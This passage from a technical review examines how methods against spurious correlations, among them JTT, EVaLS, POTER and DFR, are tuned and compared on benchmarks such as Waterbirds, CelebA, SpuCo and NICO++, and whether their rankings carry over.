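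An experiment on JTT suggests that a fairly small validation set can be enough. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT again with only part of the validation images:

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds images | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA images | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,199 | 86.7 | 19,867 | 81.1 |
| One fifth | about 240 | 84.0 | about 3,970 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | about 120 | 86.9 | about 1,990 | 81.1 |
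| One twentieth | about 60 | 76.0 | about 990 | 82.2 |

A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set contains only about 14 waterbirds on land, yet JTT lost nothing. With a twentieth, or about seven such images, its worst-group accuracy fell by 10.7 points and its lead over ERM shrank from 14.1 to 3.4. On CelebA, JTT held its score even with a twentieth. If the groups have the same shares as in the training set, this sample has only about eight blond men. (The caption of the published table wrongly places the drop on CelebA.)

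The small search probably made this possible. Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and ℓ2 penalty, three values of $T$ on Waterbirds and two on CelebA. If one of a few very different candidates is clearly the best, a noisy measurement is usually enough to identify it. A search over hundreds of combinations, many of them nearly equal, would need more images. The evidence is also weak, because there is only one score for each size, and the score for a tenth of the Waterbirds images is higher than the score for a fifth.

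### Two validation images per minority group

In fields such as medicine, the validation set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so minority examples are just as rare in it. Delzer and Bender (2026) imitated this situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. For four of their five datasets, they used 800 training and 200 validation images in two classes. In one version of each dataset, 98% of the images in each class have that class's usual spurious feature, which leaves eight training images and two validation images in each of the two minority groups.

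If a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network with a true accuracy of 70% on both minority groups has a 24% chance of getting all four images right. Among 16 such networks with independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is 99%. Worst-group validation accuracy is therefore nearly useless for telling good configurations apart when groups are this small.

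Delzer and Bender use the plain average of the four group accuracies as their main score and to decide when to stop some of the methods. This average is less erratic than the minimum, but one minority image still changes it by 12.5 points. They conclude that having so few minority examples in the validation set makes model selection and hyperparameter tuning unreliable.

They used five methods to correct networks that ordinary training had already biased. Two were DFR and GroupDRO. The other three use techniques that explain a network's outputs. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes this direction, while RR-ClArC trains the network to be insensitive to it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters each picture slightly until the network's answer changes. A teacher, either a human expert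 or an unbiased model, then judges whether the picture's actual class has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and GroupDRO, and CFKD improved generalization most consistently. CFKD does not need group labels, which are hard to use with so few minority images. But it uses the teacher's judgments, which DFR and GroupDRO do not receive, so the ranking compares methods with different kinds of supervision.

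The selection rules also differ. Delzer and Bender chose the biased starting networks by overall validation accuracy, but stopped P-ClArC and RR-ClArC based on the average over groups. Some of the improvement over the starting networks could come from using a selection rule that gives minority groups more weight.

Delzer and Bender also tested what happens when nobody supplies the group labels. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heatmap for each picture showing the regions that influenced the network's output. It then clusters similar heatmaps, and a person can give all the pictures in a cluster the same group label. They report that SpRAy works poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance. A person's sex in CelebA is a complex feature because it shows in the beard, hairstyle, chin and other details at once, so the heatmaps do not form clear clusters.

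Poor labels also harm model selection, since SpRAy labels the validation images too. Each class has 98 majority and two minority images in the validation set. Suppose SpRAy labels both minority images correctly but also marks about two majority images (2%) as minority. Half of the images in the inferred minority group are then majority images. A network that relies only on the spurious feature would score 50% on this group, although its true minority accuracy is 0%.

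## Choosing hyperparameters with fewer group labels and less computation

Group inference makes a hyperparameter search longer and dependent on group labels. The inferred groups depend on settings such as the epoch at which the reference model stops training. Researchers normally judge each setting by training a second network on the groups and measuring its worst-group validation accuracy, which requires at least one full training run per setting.

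### The cost of a search

For EIIL on SpuCoAnimals, Joshi and colleagues list two values for each of five inference hyperparameters: the reference model's learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs, and the learning rate and number of steps of the search for the split. These give 32 settings. Each can be combined with four settings of GroupDRO's learning rate and weight decay, so a full search trains 32 × 4 = 128 second networks.

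Joshi and colleagues propose using the validation set's group labels to score the inferred groups directly. A researcher would run the 32 inferences, keep the one with the best score, and train only four second networks on its groups.

On SpuCoAnimals, the reference model trains for one or two epochs and the second network for 100. The full search takes about 13,000 epochs and the shorter one about 450, roughly 29 times fewer. These counts leave out the search for the split, which does not train the network any further. The reduction factor can never exceed the number of inference settings, which is 32 for EIIL. SPARE's ranges allow 16 inference settings and eight training settings, so its reduction is at most 16-fold.

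Joshi and colleagues estimate that the saving in computation is about 100-fold. That figure applies only to the inference stage, where judging one setting takes 101 epochs if a second network must be trained and one epoch if the groups are scored after the first epoch. The ratio falls to 51 if the reference model trains for two epochs. On SpuCoSun, where the second network trains for 40 epochs, the ratio is 41 with one epoch of reference training and 21 with two. For JTT on Waterbirds, it is only six, because the best reference model trains for 60 epochs and the second network for 300.

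They also write that model selection takes 100 times more computation for group inference than for other methods, but their hyperparameter ranges do not support this. On SpuCoAnimals, a full search for EIIL takes only about 14 times as much computation as one for GroupDRO, and SSA, which they do not count as a group inference method, has the most combinations. They drew 16 configurations for every method, which makes the amount of computation much more similar across methods.

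### Scoring the inferred groups

Group inference accuracy is the share of validation images that a method correctly sorts into majority and minority. For JTT, images that the reference model misclassifies count as minority and the rest as majority. EIIL returns two environments without labeling them as majority or minority, so Joshi and colleagues try both assignments and keep the more accurate one. For SPARE, they treat each cluster of a class in turn as the majority, merge the other clusters into the minority, and keep the most accurate split.

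They report strong positive correlations between this score and final worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, though the correlations are slightly weaker for SPARE. This is promising, but a correlation can be strong because the score identifies the very bad settings, even if it ranks the good ones poorly. It would be more useful to know how much worst-group accuracy is lost by training only on the top-scoring groups. A cautious researcher could keep the best three inferences and train 12 second networks, which would still take about a tenth of the computation of EIIL's full search.

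More accurate group inference also does not always produce a better second network. When Liu and colleagues removed the misplaced majority images from JTT's error set on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell by six points, even though the smaller set would have scored higher on group inference accuracy.

The score also depends on the make-up of the validation set. The following table applies the two error sets from the invented class of 950 majority and 50 minority images to validation sets with different shares of minority images:

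| Images marked as minority | 5% minority | 50% minority | 75% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of the majority, 80% of the minority | 93.0% | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| 11% of the majority, 30% of the minority | 86.5% | 59.7% | 44.9% |
| None | 95.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| All | 5.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

If minority images make up 5% of the data, as in the validation set of SpuCoAnimals, a method that finds no minority images gets the highest score. If they make up 75%, as in the balanced validation sets of UrbanCars and SpuCoSun, marking every image as minority scores higher than the second error set.

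Joshi and colleagues therefore use different measures. They found accuracy more effective on the balanced validation sets than minimum precision, which is the lowest precision for minority images in any class, and they name SpuCoAnimals as the exception. But minimum precision ignores recall. A method that correctly marked only one image in each class as a minority image would have perfect precision but be useless for upsampling. It would be simpler to measure accuracy separately on majority and minority images and average the two, which gives the values in the 50% column whatever the make-up of the validation set.

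Group inference accuracy can mislead the choice of SPARE's number of clusters because it merges all the minority groups of a class. It may favour four clusters over two even when both divisions are random. If a class has one majority and three minority groups, all the same size, a random division into two equal clusters scores 50%. A random division into four scores 62.5%, because merging three of the four clusters gives an inferred minority the same size as the true one.

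EIIL and SPARE also have to infer groups on the validation set to get a score, and those images may be easier to sort than the training images. In SpuCoSun, the four groups of a class are equally large in the validation set, but in the training set the majority group is about 200 times as large as each minority group. A clustering algorithm might therefore split the majority group into several clusters and scatter the minority images among them. A setting that scores well on the validation set could then fail on the training set.

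### Worst-class and average accuracy

Choosing hyperparameters by group inference accuracy reduces computation but still requires group labels. *Change is Hard* (2023), which introduced SubpopBench, proposes selecting the network with the highest accuracy on its worst class. This requires only class labels.

Whether this works depends on how many minority images each class contains. Kumar's three Waterbirds networks, trained with ERM, with inferred groups and with true groups, provide an example. From their accuracies by group, one can calculate the scores they would get on a validation set with equal backgrounds and on one with the proportions of the training set:

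| | ERM | Inferred groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Worst class, equal backgrounds | 75.5 | 87.2 | 88.9 |
| Average, equal backgrounds | 85.8 | 88.9 | 92.3 |
| Worst class, training proportions | 91.8 | 92.9 | 91.6 |
| Average, training proportions | 97.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 |

When the validation set has equal backgrounds, average accuracy and worst-class accuracy both rank the networks correctly without group labels. When it has the training proportions, average accuracy reverses the order, and worst-class accuracy puts ERM slightly ahead of the network trained with true groups. The balanced Waterbirds validation set therefore contains group information even for methods that don't use its group labels, because balancing it required those labels.

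CelebA is a harder test because men make up only 6% of the blond class in its validation set (182 men and 2,874 women, according to the counts in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*). Worst-class accuracy would therefore mostly measure performance on blond women. It could still help rule out networks with low accuracy on the blond class, the smaller of the two classes, since those networks probably do badly on blond men too.

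In SpuCoAnimals, the classes are equal in size and each minority group is less than 5% of its class in the validation set, so worst-class accuracy can't benefit from class imbalance or large minority groups. It should work better on SpuCoSun, where three quarters of the images in each validation class are from minority groups.

### Groups inferred in the validation set

Another option is to infer groups in the validation set and select hyperparameters by the lowest accuracy among them. GEORGE selects its final network by the lowest accuracy in any cluster. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar criterion for EVaLS (environment-based validation and loss-based sampling).

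EVaLS starts from a trained ERM network and, like DFR, retrains only its last layer. It randomly splits the validation set into two parts and retrains on the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss images of each class in the first part. Minority images are concentrated among those with high loss, so a small $k$ gives a fairly balanced but tiny set, while a large $k$ brings back the original proportions.

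EVaLS uses the second part of the validation set to choose $k$ and the other hyperparameters. EIIL divides this part into two environments, and splitting each environment by class gives four sets for a two-class task. EVaLS selects the last layer with the highest worst environment accuracy, which is Ghaznavi and colleagues' term for a layer's accuracy on the set where it is least accurate.

The environments need not match the true groups, but they must contain different shares of minority images. Ghaznavi and colleagues measure this difference within each class and report an average of 28.7% across their datasets with spurious correlations. If these are percentage points, a class with equal numbers of images on each background might be split into environments with 64% and 36% minority images. Kumar's ERM network correctly classifies 57.3% of waterbirds on land and 93.6% of those on water.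 If its accuracy on each group were the same in both environments, it would score about 70% in the worse one. The criterion would overestimate worst-group accuracy but could still rank networks usefully.

Ghaznavi and colleagues report near-optimal worst-group accuracy without group labels on Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars has eight groups instead of the usual four, but all three datasets have only two classes. For MultiNLI and CivilComments, they present a variant that uses group labels for model selection.

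They also found that a much cruder division can work in several cases. To make it, they put a random linear layer on top of the network's features and separated the images that this layer classified correctly from the rest. On Waterbirds, its success may be due more to the balanced validation set than to the inferred environments. Even a completely random division would give a worst-environment accuracy close to worst-class accuracy, which is already a good criterion when half of each class belongs to the minority. CelebA is better evidence for inferred environments because its validation set is not balanced.

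Selecting hyperparameters without group labels has an advantage when researchers know only some of the spurious features. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset of pictures with a photograph at the top, which determines the class, and a red or green digit or item of clothing at the bottom. Both the colour and the kind of object at the bottom are spurious. The team supplied labels for the kind of object but treated the colour as unknown until the test. Methods that used less group supervision relied less on the two spurious features together. Similarly, in the earlier UrbanCars example, labels for the background alone led a researcher to prefer a network that relied on the object.

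One could also reweight the validation images so that every inferred group counts equally, and use the average accuracy instead of the lowest. This score would be less noisy, but it depends heavily on precision. The first error set of the invented class has a precision of 40%, so if it and the remaining images each get half the weight, the minority's share of the score rises from 5% to 21%. In the earlier estimate for SpuCoAnimals, where ordinary confusions between four classes fill the error set, the same reweighting would raise the minority's share only from 4.8% to about 7%, leaving about 93% of the weight on majority images.

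### Optimal transport and mean validation accuracy

*Optimal Transport Reweighting* (2026) avoids the reference model altogether. Its method, POTER, compares the training images of each class with a reference set of validation images, using features from a pretrained network. It calculates the cheapest way to move the weight of the training images onto the reference images, where the cost of a move is the squared distance between their features. The solution gives every training image $i$ a number $f_i$, which is high if the image lies in a region that the training set covers more heavily than the reference set does. The image's weight in training is then proportional to

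$$\exp(-f_i/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. The calculation takes seconds, and POTER then trains a single network.

POTER normally uses group labels both to build its reference set and to select hyperparameters. On Waterbirds, the reference set consists of the 599 validation images from the two minority groups, and POTER selects hyperparameters by worst-group validation accuracy. A variant without group labels uses all 1,199 validation images as the reference set and selects by mean validation accuracy. This variant reached 89.3% worst-group test accuracy, compared with 90.9% for the standard method.

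The 1.6-point loss is much smaller than the 24 points JTT lost on the same dataset when Liu and colleagues tuned it by average accuracy. The variant changes both the reference set and the selection rule, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the loss.

The balanced validation set helps both parts of the variant. Landbirds on water make up 5% of the landbirds in training but half of those in the reference set, so comparing the two sets shows that they need more weight. If the validation set had the same proportions as the training set, POTER would give similar weights to all images of a class. Mean accuracy would also become a poor criterion, as the calculation with Kumar's networks shows. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* acknowledges that the result probably benefits from the balanced validation set.

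The search was also small and probably started from good settings. For Waterbirds it covers two values for the sharpness of the weights and four for their upper limit, or eight combinations. The learning rate of 0.00001 and weight decay of 1 come from earlier work, and Joshi and colleagues selected the same values by worst-group accuracy for group balancing and GroupDRO on Waterbirds. Group labels may therefore have influenced the result indirectly, by showing earlier researchers that such strong regularization works.

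POTER also reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy with a random tenth of the standard reference set, about 60 images. But all other settings stayed the same, so this result does not show that 60 group labels are also enough for tuning. The variant without group labels was tried only on Waterbirds, which has four groups. POTER's results on CivilComments, which has 16 overlapping groups, use validation labels that record whether a comment mentions any identity.

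### A pseudo worst-group score

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests selection without group labels on more datasets. Its neural classification tree (NCT) first trains a network for one to three epochs. It then splits each class into an easy branch of images the network classified correctly and a hard branch of the others. The network learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and the procedure can repeat to make the tree deeper.

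To score a network, NCT sorts the validation images by the branch the network predicts for them after the first division. It takes the lowest accuracy in any branch as a pseudo worst-group accuracy. This score determines when training stops and how deep the tree grows, and it guided a search of 50 to 100 configurations per dataset.

The score differs from worst-group accuracy because all images in a predicted branch have the same predicted class, so accuracy within the branch is the share of these predictions that are correct. Suppose a network classifies 40 of the 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set as landbirds. Its accuracy on that group is 70%. If the 40 images fall into a landbird branch with 400 real landbirds, that branch scores 91%, and the mistakes do not affect the scores of the waterbird branches.

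The score nevertheless followed true worst-group accuracy well on most datasets. The table shows the rank correlation between the two over the course of training, where 1 means that they put all epochs in the same order, and the final worst-group test accuracy of three methods:

| Dataset | Rank correlation | ERM | NCT | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 63.3 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 40.3 | 86.1 | 89.3 |
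| Coloured digits, five classes | 0.90 | 0.0 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Digits with few eights | 0.43 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 96.8 |

The correlation was 0.71 on a fifth dataset, of skin lesions. The ERM and GroupDRO scores come from earlier papers. NCT's lead on Waterbirds and CelebA would be smaller against a well-tuned ERM network.

The CelebA result is the strongest evidence here that tuning can work without group labels, since blond men make up less than 1% of the validation set. But the correlations are across epochs of the same training runs, so they are better evidence for using the score to decide when to stop training than for using it to choose among 100 configurations.

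The coloured digits are the largest test, with 25 groups from five classes and five colours. In training, 99.5% of the digits have the usual colour of their class, and each minority group has only about 13 images. In the validation set, colour and class are unrelated, so about 80% of the images belong to minority groups. GEORGE, which also uses no group labels, reached 76.4% on this dataset, 3.5 points more than NCT and about two less than GroupDRO. Selection by inferred groups can thus work with 25 groups, at least if the validation set has plenty of minority images and the spurious feature is as simple as a colour. However, GEORGE reached only 53.7% on CelebA, so a good result on one dataset does not guarantee a good result on another.

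The dataset with few eights shows how such a score can fail. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the training set has only 234 eights. ERM already classifies most of them correctly, so the first, briefly trained network's errors don't clearly identify them, and the hard branch mixes eights with other digits. As a result, the pseudo score tracks true worst-group accuracy poorly, and NCT does no better than ERM. A spurious feature that is learned slowly could cause the same problem. SpuCoSun would be a direct test of this, and its validation images already have the group labels needed to compare the pseudo score with true worst-group accuracy.

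## Whether method rankings carry over between benchmarks

SPARE's success, like GEORGE's, depends on the dataset. In Joshi and colleagues' results, SPARE has the highest worst-group accuracy of the eight remedies on Waterbirds but the second lowest on SpuCoAnimals and on the slow-learned version of SpuCoSun. PDE is more consistent and ranks in the top three on all five datasets. The remedies' rankings correlate positively for all ten pairs of datasets, with coefficients from 0.17 for Waterbirds and SpuCoSun to 0.79 for UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals. With only eight methods, most of these correlations could be due to chance.

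### SubpopBench

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; not the team behind SPARE) makes a much larger comparison. Its benchmark, SubpopBench, applies 20 methods to 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical data, and took more than 10,000 training runs. Its published Waterbirds results cover 19 methods, although Joshi and colleagues write that it considers only three for spurious correlations. They may have been thinking of a side experiment on backbones, which uses only three.

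SubpopBench distinguishes spurious correlations from three other problems: rare classes, rare feature values, and feature values that never appear in training. Without any group labels, the methods improved on ERM fairly consistently for spurious correlations and rare classes, but hardly at all for the other two.

Yang and colleagues also found that, on the datasets with spurious correlations, balancing the data for the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while balancing the data for the layers below lowered it by 0.3 points. This supports DFR's approach of retraining only the last layer.

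Rankings can also reverse on a single dataset when the measure changes. Yang and colleagues computed each method's precision for every class (the share of images assigned to the class that belong to it) and took the lowest value. On CelebA, DFR has higher worst-group accuracy than ERM (90.4% versus 62.6%) but lower worst-class precision (63.2% versus 76.4%). MMD, which makes the features of different groups similar, has the lowest worst-group accuracy on CelebA (24.4%) and the highest worst-class precision (90.1%).

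### DFR on Waterbirds and NICO++

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, used the published SubpopBench scores to check whether datasets agree on which methods are best. They also ran their own evaluation of 22 methods. In the published scores, DFR is the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs with 60 classes and six settings such as grass, rock and dim light. These are some of the worst-group accuracies when group labels are available:

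| Method | Waterbirds | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 91.0 | 23.7 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 42.7 |
| GroupDRO | 78.6 | 37.8 |
| JTT | 72.0 | 40.0 |
| ERM | 69.1 | 37.6 |

LISA, which trains on blends of images from the same or different groups, does well on both datasets, so the disagreement does not hold for every method. Across the 19 methods in the published tables, the correlation between the two datasets is only −0.15, and removing DFR raises it to +0.18. Removing MMD also raises the correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA from 0.38 to 0.70.

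However, DFR's poor result on NICO++ is probably not due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 pretrained networks. With group labels, DFR beat ERM on Waterbirds with all 11, but on NICO++ it beat ERM with one network, tied with two and lost with eight.

The likely reason is a lack of data for retraining the last layer. NICO++ has up to 360 groups, with at most 25 validation images each. If DFR cuts every group to the size of the smallest, very few images may remain for each of the 60 classes. DFR's average accuracy on NICO++ is also nine points below ERM's, which suggests that the new last layer is worse in general. Without group labels, DFR can balance only the classes, so it keeps more images. It then had the highest worst-group accuracy in the main comparison on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%).

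The order of the other methods on NICO++ is less reliable. Yang and colleagues planned 50 test images per group, but several methods score 33.3%, which is impossible with 50 images, so some groups must be smaller. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, tied for 15th of 19 methods in the published scores but came first when Bell and colleagues reran the methods. On Waterbirds, LISA came first in their runs instead of DFR. Different selection rules may explain part of these changes in ranking. For the published scores with group labels, Yang and colleagues selected networks by *test* accuracy, while Bell and colleagues used validation accuracy.

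### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three tests that a benchmark for spurious correlations should pass. ERM must fail on it, meaning that ERM's accuracy differs between groups. Different methods must reach different worst-group accuracies on it. Finally, the methods that do well on it must also do well on similar benchmarks, and less consistently on dissimilar ones.

They measure the first two properties by standard deviations, across groups for ERM and across methods for worst-group accuracy. The third requires a measure of similarity, for which they introduce a statistic called $K$. It describes how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task. For each benchmark, they plot its agreement with every other benchmark against the difference in $K$ and fit a straight line. The last column of the table shows how steeply agreement falls:

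| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
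| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

The correlation between Waterbirds and another benchmark falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in their $K$ values. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, which differs from that of Waterbirds by 1.79, so its predicted correlation with Waterbirds is 0.73 lower than that of a benchmark with the same $K$ as Waterbirds.

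ImageNetBG, which replaces the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, fails all three tests. Bell and colleagues built a control, Animals vs. Plants, from photographs taken in Europe and Asia. The continent is hard to recognize from the pictures, so it is useless as a shortcut. They judge that the control still passes the first two tests and fails only the third. Unequal accuracy across groups is therefore not enough to show that a network relies on a spurious feature.

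The third test is less independent than it looks because Citybirds uses the Waterbirds construction and group sizes, but with urban or rural scenes behind the birds. Benchmarks this similar should agree for many reasons besides an equal $K$, and this pair probably makes the lines for both steeper. Each line is also based on at most about ten points.

### The statistic K

To calculate $K$, Bell and colleagues train one network with ERM and another with a reweighted loss, in which each image counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

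$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},\text{reweighted})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},\text{ERM})}.$$

$X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the images in that group and their labels. The formula does not divide by the number of images, but the published values make sense only as averages. The worst group in the Waterbirds test set has about 640 images, so if 1.32 were the total, reweighting would raise the probability of the correct class by only about 0.2% per image.

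Suppose the worst group has three images. ERM gives their correct classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, while the reweighted network gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. The products are 0.012 and 0.28, a ratio of 23.3. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.15, and dividing by three images gives $K=1.05$. Reweighting has therefore raised the geometric mean of the probabilities by a factor of $e^{1.05}$, or about 2.9.

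On this reading, the factor is 10.9 for CelebA, 3.7 for Waterbirds and 0.63 for NICO++, so on NICO++ the reweighted network is less confident in the correct answers than the ERM network.

Bell and colleagues' $K$ depends both on how often class and spurious feature occur together and on how easily the network can learn each feature. When they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds, $K$ fell, and when they added noise to the birds, it rose. $K$ can therefore rank datasets differently from a measure of co-occurrence alone. It is higher for CelebA than for Waterbirds, although Yang and colleagues put the statistical dependence between class and spurious feature at only 0.11 for CelebA and 0.67 for Waterbirds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

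$K$ also depends on confidence, which accuracy does not measure. In a two-class task, if ERM gives the correct class of an image a probability of 0.001 and the reweighted network gives it 0.1, both misclassify the image. But the image adds 4.6 to the sum before averaging. A high $K$ can therefore partly reflect ERM's high confidence in its wrong predictions.

### Low K and hard classes

ERM's accuracy varies about as much across the groups of NICO++ as across those of Waterbirds (standard deviations of 11.1 and 12.7). But NICO++ has 60 classes, and the variation may arise because some classes are harder than others in every setting. If a network recognizes one class only 40% of the time in every setting, its worst-group accuracy is at most 40%, and removing a shortcut cannot help. The reweighted network would do about as badly as ERM on this class, so $K$ would be close to zero.

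The SubpopBench results suggest that NICO++ has such classes. ERM's precision averages 85.5% over the classes but is 54.5% in the worst one. The large number of groups lowers worst-group accuracy further. If a network had a true accuracy of 84% in each of 360 groups, with 50 test images each, sampling error alone would put the lowest measured accuracy about 15 points below that.

Yang and colleagues classify NICO++ by its rare classes, rare settings and combinations missing from training, and do not list it among their datasets with spurious correlations. Joshi and colleagues describe the earlier NICO collection as a test of generalization to unseen domains. The disagreement over DFR is therefore weak evidence that method rankings differ among benchmarks for *spurious correlations*.

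A low $K$ also results when reweighting fails, so it does not prove that there is no shortcut. Reweighting cannot help the NICO++ groups that have no training images. The largest group has 811, but others may have only a few, because Yang and colleagues set aside up to 75 images per group for validation and testing. Those few images would get very large weights, and the network would probably memorize them. This could push $K$ below zero even if the network used the setting as a shortcut.

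SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun also have hard classes, but the remedies help far more on them than on NICO++. PDE's worst-group accuracy is 31 points above ERM's on SpuCoAnimals and 38 points above it on SpuCoSun, while the best method in the published SubpopBench results gains less than six points on NICO++. $K$ would therefore probably be clearly positive for both SpuCo datasets. Bell and colleagues mention the 2023 version of SpuCo but do not calculate $K$ for SpuCoAnimals, SpuCoSun or UrbanCars, and no one else seems to have published values.

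### Choosing a method by K

Bell and colleagues recommend calculating $K$ for a new dataset and using the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. They tested this rule on eight image datasets, treating each in turn as new. It gave the highest worst-group accuracy on four and tied for the highest on a fifth.

The rule scores only 0.35 points higher than GroupDRO, the best method on average over all benchmarks, and 0.5 points lower than using group balancing everywhere. The loss comes from MetaShift, where the rule picks LISA, which scores 72.3%, while group balancing scores 80.0%. On the other seven datasets, the rule is ahead of group balancing by about half a point. Bell and colleagues also find that group balancing, reweighting and GroupDRO are among the consistently high-scoring methods, so a user with group labels has a reasonable default without calculating $K$.

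$K$ also needs group labels, both to weight the training images and to find the worst test group. When Bell and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random, $K$ was less effective at detecting the spurious correlation. Label errors would affect a value of $K$ for SpuCoAnimals to some extent, because its group labels come from CLIP.

$K$ also depends on the network as well as the dataset. When Bell and colleagues changed the learning rate and batch size of both networks together, the new values of $K$ correlated with the old ones at more than 0.9, but they used only one image backbone, a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. Joshi and colleagues trained mostly frozen CLIP networks on their new datasets, and with a CLIP vision transformer the effect of slow learning changed direction for SPARE and EIIL. Yang and colleagues found that ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 39.6%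 to 82.7% across their 11 pretrained networks. One would therefore have to recalculate $K$ for each backbone before using it to explain a ranking.

### Language tasks

There is less evidence from language tasks, since SubpopBench has only two standard text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. On CivilComments, Yang and colleagues compared ERM, JTT and DFR with five language models, all small by current standards. Without group labels, JTT beat ERM by 4.0 points with BERT, the usual choice, but trailed it by 3.0 points with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture and more pretraining data. With GPT-2, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 14.7% to 49.0%. When group labels were available, DFR performed best with all five models.

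Bell and colleagues judge MultiNLI unsuitable for testing remedies because it fails their third test. This verdict is doubtful because they calculate $K$ with BERT for text and a ResNet50 for images, and they note that values from different models are not comparable. CivilComments is therefore the only benchmark that can properly be compared with MultiNLI, and a single comparison is too little evidence for the verdict.

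The $K$ of −0.15 for MultiNLI may also be misleading. In the SubpopBench results, GroupDRO raises worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 76.0%, while reweighting reaches only 68.8%. Sagawa and colleagues similarly found that GroupDRO helps on this dataset and group balancing does not. A $K$ based on reweighting could therefore fail to reflect a problem that GroupDRO can reduce. Bell and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between versions of $K$ based on the two methods, but one dataset can be an exception even when the correlation over many datasets is high.

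### Fairness measures and large vision-language models

Research on fairness asks a related question about demographic groups. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared ERM with about a dozen remedies on seven image datasets, including CelebA and Waterbirds. Most of their measures are not worst-group accuracy. *Accuracy parity*, for example, compares accuracy between two values of an attribute, such as men and women, with all classes pooled. An invented Waterbirds classifier shows the difference:

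| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 99% | 60% |
| Waterbirds | 60% | 99% |

If the four groups are equally large, accuracy is 79.5% on both backgrounds. Accuracy parity is therefore perfect, although the classifier relies heavily on the background and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. *Equalized odds*, which compares accuracy within each class, would show a gap of 39 points. *Demographic parity*, which compares how often the classifier predicts each class, would show the same gap, because the classifier predicts "waterbird" for 30.5% of the land pictures and 69.5% of the water pictures.

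Tan and colleagues add a condition that no group may do worse than under ERM, which worst-group accuracy does not require. The remedies would fail this condition if one applied it to the combinations of class and object in SpuCoSun, because they raise accuracy on the minority groups but lower it on the majority groups.

Despite these differences, most of the remedies did not reliably beat a carefully tuned ERM network, which matches the earlier results on weak baselines. Tan and colleagues used group labels to tune this network, choosing it by its accuracy on each demographic group. Combining several kinds of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) improved fairness more consistently without lowering accuracy.

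Tan and colleagues found that, among ordinary training choices, the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), its learning rate and the pretrained weights affected fairness most. Network depth, batch size and weight decay had less effect. The weight decay result is compatible with the large effect that weight decay seemed to have on ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, because Tan and colleagues use a different CelebA task, recognizing wavy hair, and pool the classes when they compare men with women.

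They also tested large vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The models came from four families (LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and Llama), had between 4 and 109 billion parameters, and were not trained on the datasets. They answered questions such as whether the person in a photo has wavy hair. Their average accuracy was higher than that of the specially trained networks, but differences between demographic groups remained. Larger models were only slightly fairer, and architecture and training method usually made more difference than size. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

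These results do not show whether the rankings of JTT, DFR or GroupDRO carry over to such models. The models answered without further training, so there was no training set on which to infer or balance groups. The gaps could come from correlations in the pretraining data, from pictures that are harder to judge for some groups, or from the wording of the question. $K$ cannot separate these causes, because calculating it requires training each model twice on data with known groups.
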